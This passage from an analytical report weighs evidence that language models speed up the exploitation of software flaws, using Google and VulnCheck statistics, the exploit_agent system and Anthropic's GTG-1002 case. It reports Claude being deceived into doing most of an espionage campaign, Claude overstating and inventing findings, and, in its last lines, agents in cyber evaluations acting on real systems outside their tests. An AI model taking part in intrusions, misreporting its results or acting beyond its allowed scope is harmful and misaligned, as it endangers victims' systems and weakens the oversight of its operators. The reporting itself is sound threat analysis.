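| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates "High Risk" | 28 | 75 |

Attackers exploited more flaws in eight months than in all of the previous year, and the monthly rate rose by 67%. The 0.23% figure will probably grow, since attackers had only days or weeks to use the flaws disclosed in August. It is also not comparable with the 2% to 7% that Al Haddad and colleagues cite for known flaws in general, because most of those have been public for much longer.

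August raised the average to 11 zero-days a month. Google counted 22 that month and an average of about nine in each of the other seven, which is closer to the 2025 average of 7.5. A rate of 11 a month would still produce about 132 in a full year. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023.

Google's researchers suggest that n-days account for most of the growth in exploitation. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about three n-days a month in 2025 and between six and seven in 2026. By this arithmetic, n-day exploitation roughly doubled, but that rise accounts for only about half of the overall increase.

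These are counts of attacks, and they contain no information about how anyone wrote the exploits. Google's researchers suggest a link to AI, writing that "it is possible" that attackers find it easier or more efficient to use language models to analyse patches, advisories and proof-of-concept code. This is plausible. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that a model looking for an n-day has far less to read than one searching a whole program for a zero-day, and the patch studies show that models can do the work. But the rise could have other causes, and the simplest is that attackers had many more flaws to choose from.

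### VulnCheck's first half of 2026

VulnCheck's figures allow a rough check of that explanation. Garrity counted 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited between January and June, 10% more than in the previous six months. Published CVEs grew by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

The 1.4% ratio and the 45% growth imply that about 4,100 CVEs appeared per month in the second half of 2025. Google's figures imply about 7,600 per month from January to August 2026. Disclosures therefore grew by nearly 90%, more than the 67% growth in exploitation that Google counted. The baselines differ, so the comparison is approximate, but attackers may well have exploited a smaller share of new flaws than before. They still had to produce more exploits in total, which language models could have helped with.

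VulnCheck's data give mixed evidence on whether exploitation is getting faster. The median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But about 200 of the CVEs published in that half-year had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, close to the comparable counts for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

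The median can fall without anyone writing exploits faster. When many new flaws appear at once, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is recent, so the exploited ones will tend to be younger too. The full version of the report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives the delay for each of the 495 flaws in broad groups:

| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | Flaws |
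|---|---|
| Exploited by the day of publication, or not yet published | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 |
| More than 2 years | 92 |

If attackers were routinely doing what the models did in the patch studies, the numbers in the second row should be rising quickly. The small numbers don't rule this out, because they stop in June, before Z.ai released GLM 5.3. Garrity also points out that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication.

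VulnCheck's and Google's counts differ partly because the two companies watch different attacks. A third of the 495 flaws VulnCheck counted are in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and especially in WordPress plugins. VulnCheck also collects reports from many other organisations. Google's count is much smaller and includes July and August, when exploitation may have accelerated.

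### Why AI-found flaws are the wrong thing to count

Garrity also looked at flaws found with AI. He combined a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, for a total of 1,061. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which he says is about the same as the general rate.

The general rate of 1.4% isn't quite comparable because its numerator includes old flaws that attackers first exploited in 2026, while its denominator includes only new CVEs. Counting only recent flaws in both would give a rate between 0.5% and 1%. Attackers might therefore exploit AI-found flaws slightly more often than other new flaws, but 14 cases are too few to tell. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.3% rate among AI-found flaws runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

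AI-found flaws might be more attractive to attackers partly because half of the flaws Google identified as AI-found allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google's researchers think this is largely because research programmes tend to use AI tools on important infrastructure. They also warn that public records undercount AI-found flaws, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE.

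The person or program that finds a flaw is usually not the one that writes the exploit for it. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more groups did so within a week, according to Help Net Security. AI found this flaw, but the attackers could have written every exploit by hand. Conversely, if an attacker used a model to exploit a flaw that a person had found, that flaw would not appear among the 14, so the share could stay at 1.3% even if language models wrote every exploit.

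Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find software flaws using its models, and reported 23,019 findings in May. Garrity traced 126 published CVEs to these findings, one of which attackers had exploited. He concludes that the evidence so far doesn't support the alarm about AI-assisted discovery, and calls the impact "real but modest".

However, most of the findings were still secret or unconfirmed. Garrity (2026) reports that only 27 of the 1,611 findings in Anthropic's public ledger had a released patch by 21 July. (His count of 126 CVEs comes from a separate list.) Attackers who rely on patches and CVE entries could therefore learn about very few of the flaws. The low number of patches is a reason to doubt that the project has improved software quickly, but it is very weak evidence about what attackers could do with a similar model.

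### An attacker's patch-to-exploit system

Recovered tools can show how an exploit was developed, unlike counts of exploited flaws. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. Its main example was exploit_agent, which Google found on a server its operator had left open to the internet.

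The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. It used several language models, some through outside companies and some on the operator's own computers. Google wrote that attackers had automated discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time". eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* noted that in September Google had still not observed an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

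Attackers seem to have used exploit_agent successfully. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst who co-wrote Google's report, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that it was the first example Google had identified of an attacker automating all three steps "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". The server also held data stolen from victims.

It is much less clear how well it worked. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* (2026) notes that Google published neither a verified list of victims nor a count of successful break-ins. The records suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but they don't show how many the operator got into. One file contained an analysis of access controls in the WordPress plugin Spectra, which shows that the system had studied the plugin, but not that it had exploited it.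 A comment in the settings described the project as a "pilot". The comments were in Russian, which is weak evidence of who was behind it.

The stolen data may also have come from other attacks. The same server held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring internal networks and installing back doors on websites. These are tools for a multi-stage campaign, but their presence doesn't mean an agent ran them.

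Of the known tools used by real attackers, exploit_agent most closely matches a laboratory test. It followed the same steps as Epoch AI's Firefox test, from choosing a fix to running the exploit. Its targets were probably much easier, because exploiting a flaw in a website plugin usually doesn't require building memory primitives or escaping a sandbox. Its operator could also tolerate a high failure rate. Vanderlee expects the greater reach of automated campaigns to make up for any fall in their success rate.

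### Other signs of AI in attackers' tools

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described attackers who had a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool, and the attackers planned to use it on a large scale. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the attackers' own mistakes probably hindered them. The case is evidence of AI-assisted exploit development, but not of a successful campaign.

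The evidence is weaker for an August campaign against PaperCut, a print management program. Information Age reports that the attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets, and that they went after hundreds of organisations. Cybersecurity360 describes the same evidence more cautiously, as signs that the attackers may have used AI to prepare their code faster.

Some attackers use existing AI tools instead of building their own. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing security, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. Google found that tools of this kind "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic that make them easier to catch, but cyber ranges without active defenders don't penalise those traces.

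John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat team, said that attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at much greater scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. If he is right, these tools are a greater threat to offices that patch slowly than to those that patch quickly, and neither should expect entirely new kinds of attack. Google sells security services and recommends AI-based defence against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking urgent.

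### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The most detailed public account of a model's role in a whole campaign came from Anthropic in November 2025. In mid-September, the company had detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

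People built the system around Claude and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic describes this division of labour:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Little | Selected the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems, several at a time | Light supervision |
| Exploitation | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to an active attack |
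| Moving through the network | Collected logins and tested where they worked | Approved the use of logins on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched the data and sorted it by value | Approved what to take |
| Record-keeping | Documented the attack throughout | Used the records to continue the work |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign.

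That percentage doesn't show how much the model decided. Most of the work in an attack is scanning, trying logins and reading files, so a model can do nearly all of it while people make every decision that determines the outcome. The attackers' software also contributed to the results, as Incalmo did in Singer and colleagues' tests.

Claude made errors that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Someone had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

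The campaign relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, with little advanced exploit development. It is therefore better evidence that a model can link the stages of an attack than that it can write difficult exploits. It also shows that 2025 models could be useful to attackers despite their low scores on exploit tests.

Outside researchers doubted parts of the account. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders normally use to check a report and search their own networks. It also did not explain how it had calculated the 80% to 90% figure. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Others objected that attackers had automated scans and exploits with similar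 tools for years.

Anthropic also corrected its announcement, changing its description of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. None of this shows that the campaign didn't happen. Anthropic had logs of Claude's activity, but nobody outside the company could examine them, so its order of events is more believable than its estimate of Claude's autonomy. The company also had mixed incentives, because the account was embarrassing but advertised Claude's capabilities.

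Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, wrote in March 2026 that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", according to Hindustan Times. A few AI-run campaigns would not contradict that, since Mandiant was describing breaches in general.

In 2026, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported a case from Google in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource, then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours. That September, Anthropic described attackers who had used Claude for reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft against several victims, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026). Agents undergoing cyber evaluations that year also acted on real systems outside their tests, without any attacker directing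 them.
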